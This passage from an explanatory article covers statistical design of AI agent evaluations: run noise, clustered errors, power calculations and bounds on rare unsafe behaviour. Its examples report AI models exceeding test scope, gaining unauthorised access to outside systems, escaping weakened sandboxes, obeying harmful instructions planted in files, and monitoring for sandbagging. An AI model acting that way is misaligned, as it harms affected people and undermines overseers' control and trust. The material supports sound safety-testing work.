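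Milletarì and Kundu simulated the mistake of pooling all the runs. They drew success probabilities for 20 tasks uniformly at random between 0 and 1, then simulated 20 runs of each task. The mean was 0.4825, with a standard error of 0.073 when they kept the tasks separate and 0.025 when they pooled the 400 runs. Adding runs per task kept shrinking the pooled standard error, but it can't bring the correct one below about 0.065 on average with 20 such tasks.

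### Dividing a budget

The next table uses the shop's variances to compare ways of spending 100 runs.

| Design | Standard error for requests of this kind | Standard error for the requests tested |
|---|---|---|
| 10 requests, 10 runs each | 0.103 | 0.034 |
| 20 requests, 5 runs each | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 50 requests, 2 runs each | 0.055 | 0.034 |
| 100 requests, 1 run each | 0.046 | 0.034 |

The best design for estimating the average over a wider population is 100 requests with one run each. Repeating tasks can remove at most 1 − ICC of the single-run variance, or 54% for the shop. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the limit is two thirds, and four runs per question remove half of the variance.

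This comparison assumes that new tasks are free. If writing and checking a task costs as much as r runs, the best number of runs per task is

m = √(r × within-task variance / between-task variance)

With r = 10, the shop should run each request about three times. Fifteen requests with three runs each would cost slightly less than ten requests with ten runs each (195 units versus 200) and lower the standard error from 0.103 to 0.094.

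With one run per task, testers also can't tell how precise the score is for a fixed set of tasks, because that depends on how often repeated runs disagree. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) propose running every task once and repeating a random subset. They ran 880 coding problems once and repeated 220 of them, for a total of 1,100 outputs. They then used the number of disagreements to calculate a confidence interval for the average over five planned runs per problem. In 15 of 16 model configurations, this interval was narrower on average than one calculated from runs picked at random, with a median reduction of 30.6%.

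The shop could similarly run 80 requests once and then run 20 of them again. The standard error for requests of this kind would be 0.049, only slightly larger than with 100 requests, and the 20 pairs would give a rough estimate of how often two runs disagree.

Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for repeats, even when temperature 0 removes the noise between runs. Miller gives the example of true-or-false questions whose success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so every probability becomes 0 or 1. The within-task variance falls from 1/6 to zero, but the between-task variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total stays at 1/4. A single-run score is no more precise than before, and repeats can no longer improve it.

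### Related tasks

The variance formula assumes that the tasks are independent. Benchmark developers often write several tasks about the same document, customer account or software project, and an agent that struggles with one of them will tend to struggle with the others. If each group contains b tasks, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the mean is larger by a factor of about

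1 + (b − 1)ρ

Suppose the shop writes 100 requests, five from each of 20 templates, with a correlation of 0.3. The factor is 2.2, so the 100 requests give about as much information as 45 independent ones.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add the products of deviations within each group to the usual variance. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was 1.34 points, about three times the ordinary 0.44. Repeated runs of one task also form a cluster. With ten runs per task and an ICC of 0.46, clustering multiplies the variance by 5.1 and the standard error by about 2.3, which accounts for nearly all of the gap between the shop's standard errors of 0.044 and 0.103.

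Such errors seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small.

### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Suppose the shop tests a new version of its agent on the same ten requests, with ten runs per request. The new version succeeds in 10, 9, 10, 10, 10, 6, 9, 8, 3 and 4 runs, which raises the average success rate from 73% to 79%. If the two averages are treated as independent, the standard error of the six-point gain is 13.3 points. But that figure includes variation in difficulty between requests, which affects both versions.

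A paired comparison removes it by subtracting one version's success rate from the other's on each request. The standard error is the standard deviation of these ten differences divided by √10, or 0.052. The variance behind it is

Var(difference) = (variance of the true differences across tasks + (within-task variance of A + within-task variance of B)/m) / n

Pairing has cut the standard error by about 60% without any extra runs, but a gain of 0.06 is still only slightly larger than the standard error. For these ten requests alone, the standard error is 0.048, so the shop can't be confident that the new version is better even on the requests it tested.

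Repeated runs help more in a paired comparison than in estimating a single score, because pairing removes much of the variance between tasks but leaves the run noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that run noise typically made up most of the remaining variance. Its rule of thumb for many benchmarks is that, with one paired run per task, the total variance is about M(1 − M), where M is the success rate.

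Testers who compare many agents also have to allow for the number of comparisons. Ten equally good agents make 45 pairs, and at the 5% level about two of these would differ significantly by chance. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies standard corrections for this, such as Holm's method, to every pair, not only those a user chooses to report.

### How many runs it takes to detect a two-point gain

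Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually plan for 80% power at the 5% significance level. The true difference must then be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. The threshold for significance is 1.96, and adding 0.84 makes the result exceed it 80% of the time.

Bjarnason and colleagues applied this to SWE-bench Verified. If one full run of the 500 tasks has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two agents' averages over m full runs has a standard error of σ√(2/m). Setting the difference Δ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for m gives

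m = 2 × (2.80 × σ/Δ)²

The calculation uses σ = 1.5 points, the median in the experiments. To detect a gain of two points, m = 2 × (2.80 × 1.5/2)² = 8.8, so each agent needs nine full runs, or 4,500 attempts. Detecting a one-point gain takes 36 full runs per agent. With one full run each, the test reliably detects only gaps of about six points or more, so the usual single-run comparison can't reliably detect many published improvements of two or three points.

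This calculation covers only the 500 tasks in the benchmark, because σ measures only run noise. A claim that the new agent is two points better on similar software problems also has to allow for gains that differ between tasks. The number of tasks it requires is

n = 2.80² × (variance of the true differences + (within-task variance of A + within-task variance of B)/m) / Δ²

With σ = 1.5, each agent's within-task variance is about 0.11. Suppose the true gain also varies across tasks, with a variance of 0.02 (a standard deviation of 14 points). With 500 tasks, each agent now needs about 41 full runs instead of nine. Running each agent once on about 4,800 tasks would also be enough, and would take about a quarter as many attempts. If the variance of the true gain were above about 0.025, no number of repeats on 500 tasks would be enough, and the developer would have to find more tasks.

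Miller gives a similar formula and an example in which detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions. The example mistakenly uses 1/9 for the variance of the difference between two scores. If each score has a variance of 1/12 and their correlation is 0.5, the variance of the difference is 1/12, which reduces the answer to about 727 questions. The example also assumes no run noise. Testers can eliminate this noise on multiple-choice questions by reading the model's answer probabilities directly, but they can't do this for agents. If each model answered every question once, with the average noise from Miller's earlier example, the test would need about 3,600 questions.

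The rule of thumb from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* gives a first estimate of how many tasks are needed. At a success rate of 73% with one run per agent on each task, detecting a five-point gain takes about 2.80² × 0.197/0.05² = 620 tasks, and detecting a ten-point gain takes about 155.

Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, studied how much of a benchmark a tester must run to reach the same verdict on two agents as the complete results give. Huang replayed published results in random order, allowing at most 5% wrong verdicts of either kind and up to a quarter of comparisons to remain undecided. AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app tasks, needed 15% of its tasks, τ-bench 25% and SWE-bench Verified 90%. SWE-bench Lite still had not met these targets at 95%.

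These figures apply when any lead counts, even one task. SWE-bench Lite met the targets earlier when a lead had to be at least five points. The analysis also assumes the recorded results are correct. A one-task lead on SWE-bench is far smaller than the noise between runs, so a tester who runs 90% of the tasks to reproduce that lead may only be reproducing a chance result.

### Intervals for small tests

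The usual 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of many independent results are approximately normally distributed. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) accept this method for benchmarks with thousands of questions but argue against it for those with fewer than a few hundred. In their simulations with 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true success rate only 92.5% of the time, and even less often with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results, also failed.

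If an agent passes all ten requests in a single run of each, the estimated standard error is zero, as it was for pass^k, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. With nine passes it runs from 71% to 109%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which for N independent results with a success rate of p̂ is

(p̂ + z²/2N ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/N + z²/4N²)) / (1 + z²/N), with z = 1.96

This gives 72% to 100% for ten passes and 60% to 98% for nine. The other method they recommend, a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, also gives about 72% to 100% for ten passes.

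Both of these simple intervals assume independent results, so they suit a test with one run per task or repeated runs of a single task, but not the shop's full table. In simulations with clustered data, only a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own success rate worked at every sample size. Paired comparisons of small tests gave a similar result. The simulations somewhat favoured the Bayesian methods because they drew the true values from the distributions those methods assumed, but Bowyer and colleagues found that the Bayesian intervals were generally still no worse than the normal ones when those distributions were changed.

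A simpler partial remedy is for the shop to replace 1.96 with 2.26, the value from Student's t distribution for ten tasks. The interval for requests of this kind then runs from 50% to 96%, which is too wide to help much in deciding whether to deploy the agent.

### Giving uncertain tasks more runs

For a fixed task set, the best allocation gives each task runs in proportion to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the task's success rate. If the shop's observed rates were exactly right, this would reduce the run-noise variance of its average by 42%. But the four of its ten requests that the agent never failed would get no runs, although they may still fail occasionally.

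Using early results to decide when to stop can also bias the score. Suppose testers run each task twice, stop if the two runs agree, and otherwise do eight more. If a task has a success rate of p = 0.9, both runs pass 81% of the time and the task scores 1. The runs disagree 18% of the time, and the ten-run average then has an expected value of 0.82. The expected score is therefore 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.82 = 0.958, almost six percentage points too high. The rule lowers the scores of tasks with low success rates in the same way, so it exaggerates consistency on both kinds of task. The average across tasks is also wrong unless the errors happen to cancel.

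Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid this bias in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* by working in two stages. They give every task the same number of pilot runs, estimate how noisy each task is, and use the estimates to divide the remaining runs, with at least one new run for every task. For each task, they average the results of each stage separately, then combine the two averages using a weight chosen before the test. The combined score is unbiased because the pilot results affect only the number of new runs, not their outcomes or the weight. They use a statistical model that pools information across tasks, so a task that passes every pilot run still counts as slightly uncertain.

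Across 107 combinations of model and benchmark, this reduced the variance by an average of 12.8% with a budget of eight runs per task and 33.6% with 64. Knowing the success probabilities exactly would have reduced it by about 60%. A 12.8% lower variance makes the standard error only about 7% smaller, which may not justify the extra complexity at eight runs per task. The experiments used questions and programming problems instead of agent tasks, and the method helps only with the average for a fixed set of tasks. For requests of this kind in general, the shop's standard error would fall only from 0.103 to 0.098 even if it removed all its run noise.

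*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing once the estimates are precise enough or have stopped improving. In nine trials on question-answering and writing tests, it would have saved 57% to 97% of about 2,000 planned runs, and its scores differed from those of the full tests by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Early stopping is risky when the event of interest is rare, because testers may stop before it happens. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, the tool keeps testing for longer by treating the interval around its estimate as five times wider than it is.

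Testers may also want to find serious failures instead of estimating an average. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) directs runs of interactive agents towards tasks where failures are likely and would do the most harm. This is a sensible way to look for faults, but the raw failure rate will overstate how often the agent fails on ordinary work.

### Matching the design to the purpose

Estimating one task's success rate with a standard error of 0.1 takes 25 runs if the rate is 0.5 and nine if it is 0.9, however many other tasks are tested. An average across tasks, such as pass^k, needs both enough tasks and enough runs. The shop's pass^5 of 0.48 has a standard error of about 0.05 as an estimate for the ten requests tested, but 0.15 as an estimate for all requests of this kind, because pass^5 varies widely between requests.

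| Purpose | What must be large | Minimum design |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score for a population of tasks | Number of independent tasks | One run per task |
| Mean score for a fixed task set | Total number of runs, spread over every task | One run per task, with some tasks repeated to show the precision |
| Ranking agents on similar tasks | Number of tasks that all the agents attempt, then runs per task | One run per agent on each shared task |
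| Consistency on a particular task | Runs of that task | About 10 to 25 runs for a rough estimate |
| Average consistency across tasks | Number of tasks with repeats | Two runs per task |
| pass^k | Runs per task, and also the number of tasks if the claim goes beyond the test set | At least k runs per task, and preferably several times k |

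## Sample sizes for claims that unsafe behaviour is rare

A shop might accept an agent that leaves one refund in ten unfinished, but not an agent that pays an impostor one time in ten. Testers need many more runs to show that a harmful action is rare than to estimate an average score, and they usually need more tasks as well.

### Safety verdicts also vary between runs

Developers often test whether a model refuses dangerous requests by sending each request once. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four chat models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 responses. Another language model labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label.

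These were small chat models without tools, and part of the measured inconsistency came from the scoring. On average across the four models, 24.9% of requests flipped, but this drops to 11.4% if partial answers count as refusals. The judge was also inconsistent, giving mixed labels for nine of the 154 requests to which one model gave five identical responses at temperature 0. The share of requests that flip also grows with the number of runs. If a model obeys a request 5% of the time, about 64% of tests with 20 runs will show both outcomes, compared with only 23% of tests with five runs.

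For one of the models, a single response matched the majority label of all 20 responses 92.5% of the time, and three responses matched it 95.1% of the time. Larsen therefore recommends at least three responses per request. But the majority label is a poor target for a safety test, because a model that complies with a dangerous request in nine of 20 responses can still count as refusing it. Three responses would also usually miss a failure that happens once in a hundred responses.

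Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. If each run had a 21% chance of this behaviour, a tester who stopped after five runs would have had a 31% chance of missing it.

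#### Steady totals

Repeated safety tests can give similar totals even if many individual verdicts change. In *SkillSafetyBench*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) test agents on ordinary jobs after planting harmful instructions in the files the agents consult. They ran GPT-5.4 in the Codex scaffold three times on the same 60 cases. The agent behaved unsafely in 25, 25 and 29 of them, from which the researchers conclude that the overall rate is relatively stable.

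The totals are weak evidence about individual cases, because independent changes in opposite directions cancel out. If the agent had a 44% chance of behaving unsafely in every case, three totals would be at least this close together about 30% of the time.

The 60 cases form 30 categories of two cases each. The number of unsafe outcomes was the same in all three runs for 16 categories, varied by one for 11, and varied by two for the other three. At least one case must have changed verdict in each of the 11 categories, and both cases in each of the three, so the verdict changed on at least 17 of the 60 cases. But if every case had had the same 44% chance of an unsafe outcome, only about five categories would have had the same count in all three runs. Most cases therefore lean strongly towards one outcome, which affects how much repeated runs can show.

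### What a clean record rules out

Suppose an agent fails with probability q in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that N runs contain no failure is (1 − q)ᴺ. By the usual convention, testers rule out any q that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time, so the highest remaining rate satisfies

(1 − q)ᴺ = 0.05, or q = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

If an agent shows no unsafe behaviour in ten runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate of unsafe behaviour is 25.9%. For a large number of runs N, all without unsafe behaviour, the bound is approximately 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three.

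| Clean runs | Highest rate not ruled out | Chance of a clean record if the true rate is 1% | If it is 0.5% | If it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% | 61% | 90% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 5% |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared eight public safety benchmarks with these requirements. The benchmarks contain between 250 and 2,100 prompts each. Seven have the 299 needed to claim a rate below 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed to claim a rate below 0.1%.

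The 5% in the formula is the chance that an agent whose true rate is exactly at the bound would pass. The chance that the true rate is above the bound is a different quantity, because it also depends on what the tester believed beforehand. A tester who initially treated every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely would, after 299 clean runs, put the chance of a rate above 1% at 4.9%. Someone who had just seen an earlier version of the agent fail often should probably be less confident that the rate is below 1%.

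A clean record also depends on the grader detecting failures. Jin and colleagues compared their rule-based grader with a language-model judge on all 155 benchmark cases. For the same GPT-5.4 agent, the rules flagged 69 unsafe outcomes and the judge flagged 66. They disagreed on 11 cases, including four that only the judge counted as unsafe. If a grader catches a share s of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate has to be divided by s. With a grader that catches 80% of failures, 299 clean runs rule out failure rates above about 1.25% instead of 1%.

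In a September 2026 document on its Mythos 5.1 model, Anthropic reports that its monitoring found no sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). To work out an upper limit on the rate of sandbagging from this, a reader needs to know how many model outputs the monitoring covered and what share of sandbagging it would have caught. Even if the monitoring caught every case, it would take about 30,000 independent runs without sandbagging to support a claim that the rate is below 0.01%.

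### When some runs fail

A single failure doesn't make the record useless. If k of the N runs fail, the upper bound is the value of q at which k or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time:

Σ C(N, j) qʲ (1 − q)ᴺ⁻ʲ = 0.05, summed from j = 0 to k

This is the exact binomial bound, or Clopper-Pearson bound. With k = 0, it reduces to the clean-record formula. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) use the bound in *CORE-RL* to decide whether to accept control software from an outside supplier. They give it as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and N − k, which most spreadsheets and statistics packages can calculate directly. One failure in 299 runs gives a bound of about 1.6%.

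Unlike the usual normal approximation, the exact method never rules out the true rate more often than its stated error rate, however small the test. But it requires independent runs. GS and colleagues draw a new starting state and new random noise for each simulator run.

#### Rejecting agents that are safe enough

The 299-run test rarely passes an agent with a failure rate above 1%, but it also often rejects agents that meet the standard comfortably. An agent with a true rate of 0.5% has a 78% chance of at least one failure in 299 runs, which means rejection. Even an agent with a true rate of 0.1% has about a one in four chance of being rejected.

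Testers can reduce this error by running a longer test and allowing a few failures. Each test in the next table passes an agent with a 1% failure rate at most 5% of the time.

| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | If it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 99% |
| 12 | about 1,940 | 82% | nearly 100% |

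An agent only twice as safe as the standard therefore needs a test more than six times as long to have a good chance of passing. If the agent is ten times as safe, allowing one failure is enough. Testers must choose the number of allowed failures in advance. If a team planned 299 runs, saw one failure and then extended the test to 473, an agent that fails 1% of the time would have two chances to pass, and the probability of wrongly passing it would be above 5%.

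Repeating the whole test after a failure is worse. An agent with a 2% failure rate has a 13% chance of completing 100 runs without a failure. If its developers can repeat the test up to four times, its chance of passing at least once rises to about 51%.

### The robot-skill exams

Bai, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, used a test that allowed no safety failures. They had coding agents write control programs, which they call skills, for a simulated robot with two arms. The tasks included stacking bowls, hanging up a mug and putting a phone on a stand. They tested each finished skill on 100 new table layouts, with no retakes. To pass, a skill had to succeed at least 95 times and never trigger a safety abort. About four in five aborts happened because the robot pushed an object out of the workspace, and the rest because it dropped one below the table.

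The main coding agent, Claude Code, produced 20 skills. Twelve of them succeeded at least 95 times, but five of those twelve failed the exam because of between one and four aborts. Of two skills for the phone task, one passed with no aborts and the other failed with one.

Bai and colleagues calculate that after 100 clean runs, the abort rate could still be as high as 3.6%. The figure in the table of clean records is 3.0% because it is a one-sided limit, with the whole 5% error on the upper side, whereas they use a two-sided interval with 2.5% on each side. Testers who only need an upper limit can use the one-sided figure, but they should say that it is one-sided.

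To find out whether bad luck had decided the results, they ran four of the skills that had failed on 300 more layouts each.

| Skill | Aborts in 100 exam runs | Aborts in 300 further runs | 95% interval from the 300 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone on stand | 1 | 0 | 0% to 1.2% |
| Hanging mug | 1 | 3 | 0.2% to 2.9% |
| Two bowls, third attempt | 4 | 8 | 1.2% to 5.2% |
| Two bowls, second attempt | 2 | 11 | 1.8% to 6.5% |

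The phone skill probably failed by chance. The mug skill has an abort rate of around 1%, and a skill with that rate would pass the exam 37% of the time, so its result was mostly a matter of chance. Failing the two bowl skills was correct, though the one with fewer aborts in the exam had more in the longer test.

All four of these skills had failed, so the longer test could reveal unfair rejections but not lucky passes. One of the seven skills that passed later had a safety abort in a separate test of how well the skills could be reused. This is consistent with its clean exam, which showed only that its abort rate was unlikely to exceed about 3%. A team with runs to spare should repeat the test on some of the agents that passed, because those are the ones it will deploy.

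### Repeated runs of the same task

Every robot exam used 100 different layouts, whereas agent tests often use far fewer tasks and repeat each one. If some tasks are much more dangerous than others, thirty safe runs of a harmless task show little about how the agent would behave on a dangerous one.

Suppose an agent runs 30 times on each of 100 randomly chosen tasks and never fails. If the 3,000 runs were independent, they would rule out failure rates above 0.1% by the rule of three. To allow for the repeats, testers can divide the number of runs by the clustering factor used for ordinary averages, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the ICC of the failures. With an ICC of 0.5, the factor is 15.5, so the 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 194 independent runs and rule out only failure rates above about 1.5%.

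Kaur warns that this adjustment is only a rough guide for rare failures. It correctly describes the variance of an average, but two sets of tasks with the same ICC can have different chances of producing no failures. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model instead, which assumes that the tasks' failure probabilities follow a beta distribution. With an ICC of 0.5, this model gives a bound of about 0.75% for the 3,000 runs. But if some tasks fail half the time and the rest never fail, the bound is about 1.5%, even though the ICC is also about 0.5.

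| How failures are spread over tasks | Highest average rate not ruled out by 3,000 clean runs |
|---|---|
| Every task has the same failure probability (ICC 0) | 0.1% |
| Failure probabilities follow a beta distribution (ICC 0.5) | 0.75% |
| Some tasks fail half the time, the rest never (ICC about 0.5) | 1.5% |
| Some tasks always fail, the rest never (ICC 1) | 3.0% |

In the last row, the first run of each task shows whether that task always fails, so the other 29 runs add no information. The test therefore amounts to 100 tasks with no failures, and up to about 3% of tasks in the wider population could still always fail. If the testers had run 3,000 randomly chosen tasks once each with no failures, the bound would be 0.1% in all four cases, because each run would be an independent draw from the whole population. For claims about how rare a failure is across many tasks, new tasks are therefore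 never worse than repeats and usually much better.

Repeats do count fully if the claim covers only the 100 tasks tested. The average failure rate on those tasks is then below 0.1% by the same 5% convention, whatever the ICC. Differences between tasks make this bound conservative, because for a given average rate, tasks with uneven failure probabilities are less likely to produce zero failures than tasks with equal ones. Any one task could still have a failure rate of up to 9.5%, since it has only 30 runs.

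#### Where the ICC can come from

If a test finds no failures, the ICC is undefined, so the results can't show which row of the table applies. They are consistent with a small risk on every task and also with a few very dangerous tasks that the test happened to miss.

Testers could take the ICC from an earlier version of the agent that did fail, or from a similar test. The category counts from SkillSafetyBench imply an ICC of at most about 0.62, because the verdict changed on at least 17 of the 60 cases. But those failures were common, and rare ones may depend more or less on the task. The ICC for ordinary success is an even worse substitute. The shop's 0.46 describes how strongly the request affects whether the agent finishes the job, which may have little to do with whether it would pay an impostor. Without good evidence about the ICC, the cautious choice is to assume it is 1 and count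 each task once.

#### Failures with a common cause

Real incidents can be even more tightly clustered. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during security tests. An initial search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them, and the fourth was in a set of transcripts that the search had overlooked. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

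Dividing four by 481 million would give a misleading failure rate. All four incidents happened in tests built by one outside partner. The model was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Transcripts in which the model had no such opportunity provide almost no evidence of what it would do if it had one. Similarly, the shop can't count a request from a genuine customer as evidence that its agent never pays impostors.

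Developers also need to say whether they are counting prompts or responses. Kaur discusses a test of the much older Claude 2, in which the model answered 328 harmful prompts five times each. Anthropic reported that four prompts led to a harmful response, which suggests that between 0.33% and 3.09% of such prompts can do so. But users receive individual responses, and Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. The number could be anywhere between four and 20.

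### A clean record against a single failure

People tend to assume that one observed failure outweighs any number of clean runs. Kaur tests this assumption by comparing two hypotheses, that an agent's failure rate is some value p or that it is half of that. The strength of the evidence is the ratio between the probabilities of the result under the two hypotheses. For a clean record of N runs, the ratio is

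((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))ᴺ

If exactly one of N runs fails, the exponent is N − 1 and the whole ratio is multiplied by 2, because a failure is twice as likely in each run at the higher rate. The next table uses 520 runs, the size of the popular benchmark AdvBench.

| Rates compared | No failures in 520 runs | One failure in 520 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | 13.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 6.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
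| 0.5% or 0.25% | 3.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 0.2% or 0.1% | 1.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.2 to 1 for the higher rate |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | 1.3 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.5 to 1 for the higher rate |
| 0.01% or 0.005% | 1.03 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.9 to 1 for the higher rate |

For very rare failures, a single failure is stronger evidence than a clean record, as is usually assumed. A clean record of 520 runs hardly changes the odds between failure rates of 0.01% and 0.005%, while a single failure in 520 runs nearly doubles them in favour of the higher rate. If the lower rate is kept at half the higher one, the two results are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is about 0.13%, and the clean record is stronger above that. This threshold is roughly 0.69/N, where N is the number of runs, so it falls as the test gets longer.

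Kaur presents this as a reason to take clean records more seriously. That is fair, but the two results support opposite conclusions at the crossing point and only up to about twice that rate. Above 0.27%, one failure in 520 runs is also evidence for the lower rate, because testers would have expected more failures (about five at 1%, for example). A clean record therefore outweighs a failure that counts against the agent only in the narrow range between 0.13% and 0.27%.

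The comparison also depends on the question. If the question is whether an agent can ever behave in a particular unsafe way, one reproducible failure proves that it can, but no number of clean runs proves that it can't.

#### How strong the evidence has to be

How much evidence a tester needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator considers a failure rate of 1% unacceptable and 0.5% acceptable, starts with even odds between them, and thinks that approving an unsafe agent would be 100 times worse than delaying a safe one. The agent then needs 915 runs without a failure to shift the odds to 100 to 1 in favour of the acceptable rate. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it needs 9,204 runs, and for 0.01% and 0.005% it needs about 92,000.

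When adding more test prompts becomes impractical, testers need a test on which safe and unsafe agents differ more. Kaur gives the example of experts who try to provoke a particular failure. If they would succeed against 90% of unsafe agents but only 10% of acceptable ones, a single failed attempt multiplies the odds that the agent is acceptable by nine. With a fixed set of prompts, the same shift would take about 4,400 runs without a failure if unsafe agents fail in 0.1% of runs and acceptable ones in 0.05%.

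The example's percentages are invented, and real ones are hard to obtain. To measure the first percentage, testers have to try the same methods on an agent known to have the fault. They also have to count a whole campaign as one trial, even if it involves a hundred messages, because each message builds on the last. A high success rate is uninformative by itself, because if the experts can also make 90% of acceptable agents fail, being unable to make a particular agent fail is no evidence about which kind it is.

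### Comparing two low failure rates

Showing that one agent is safer than another usually takes more runs than showing that its failure rate is low. If an agent completes 299 runs without a failure, that is enough to rule out a failure rate of 1%. Kaur calculates that testers would need about 4,670 prompts per model to distinguish a rate of 1% from a rate of 0.5% with 80% power.

When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it reported fewer sandbox escapes in controlled tests (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files and networks an agent can reach. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos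 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

The improvement over Mythos 5 is so large that a few dozen independent runs of each model would be enough to detect it. The difference from Opus 5.5 is another matter. The number of runs needed per model, for 80% power at the 5% level, is

N = 2.80² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Reliably distinguishing rates of 0.031 and 0.033 would take about 120,000 independent runs of each model. With 1,000 runs each, the difference of 0.2 percentage points would have a standard error of 0.8 points. Unless the test was very large, the published rates give no reason to think that Mythos 5.2 is either safer or less safe than Opus 5.5 in this respect.

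A paired comparison, with both models run on the same scenarios, could considerably reduce the number of runs needed. In the best case, where Opus 5.5 fails every scenario that Mythos 5.2 fails plus a few more, about 3,900 pairs of runs would be enough. Such perfect overlap is unlikely because results vary randomly between runs.

Testers can also count a more common event that comes before the harmful one. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that gives models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes, where something outside the sandbox would help them finish. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to misbehave much less often. Detecting a 10% relative reduction takes about 3,500 runs per model if the starting rate is 30%, and about 44,000 if it is 3.3%.

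The drawback is that one rate may change without the other. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that recent models still reach outside the sandbox fairly often, but misbehave there far less often than earlier models did. A change that makes a model reach outside less often would probably reduce misbehaviour too, but testers would have to check that separately.

### Consistency scores and rare failures

A high ICC does not show that failures are rare. Suppose an agent always pays an impostor on five of 100 requests and never does so on the others. Its outcomes are perfectly consistent, so its ICC for this failure is 1, but it fails 5% of the time. An agent with a 0.1% chance of failing on each request has an ICC of 0 but fails one-fiftieth as often.

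Pass^k normally measures whether the agent finishes its tasks, so leaving a ticket open lowers the score as much as sending money to a criminal. Testers can calculate it for safety alone by counting every run without a harmful action as a success. But an agent with a 1% chance of harm on every task would have a pass^10 of about 90%, and one with a 0.1% chance would have about 99%. These scores look similar, although the first agent causes harm ten times as often.

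Testers should treat a perfect pass^10 like any other record with no failures. Suppose each of the shop's ten test requests gave the agent a chance to pay an impostor, and it never did so in the 100 runs. For those ten requests, the shop can rule out an average failure rate above 3.0%. If the request alone determines whether the agent fails, the 100 runs provide only as much evidence about other requests of the same kind as ten runs would, and the shop can rule out only failure rates above 25.9% for them. To lower that limit to 1%, the shop would need one clean run on each of 299 different requests, chosen at random from those in which an impostor might ask for money.

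## From test runs to a claim about deployment

A failure rate measured in tests estimates how likely a single run is to fail under test conditions. The shop's agent will handle thousands of requests, some much longer than those in the test and some from people who have studied how it behaves. A claim about what will happen in the shop therefore needs facts that aren't in the test results, starting with how often the agent will be used.

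### Cumulative exposure

If each run fails with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in H runs is

1 − (1 − q)ᴴ

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) examines rules for letting an agent act without human approval. If testers have shown only that the failure rate is at most 0.5%, 1,000 unattended actions could still produce five failures on average, with a 99.3% chance of at least one.

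That is the worst case the bound allows. Establishing a bound of 0.5% takes 598 clean runs. After those runs, a tester who started by treating every failure rate as equally likely would put the chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000 runs at about 63%, which is still far too high for an action that must never happen.

| Runs in deployment | Chance of at least one failure if the rate is 1% | If it is 0.1% | If it is 0.01% |
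|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
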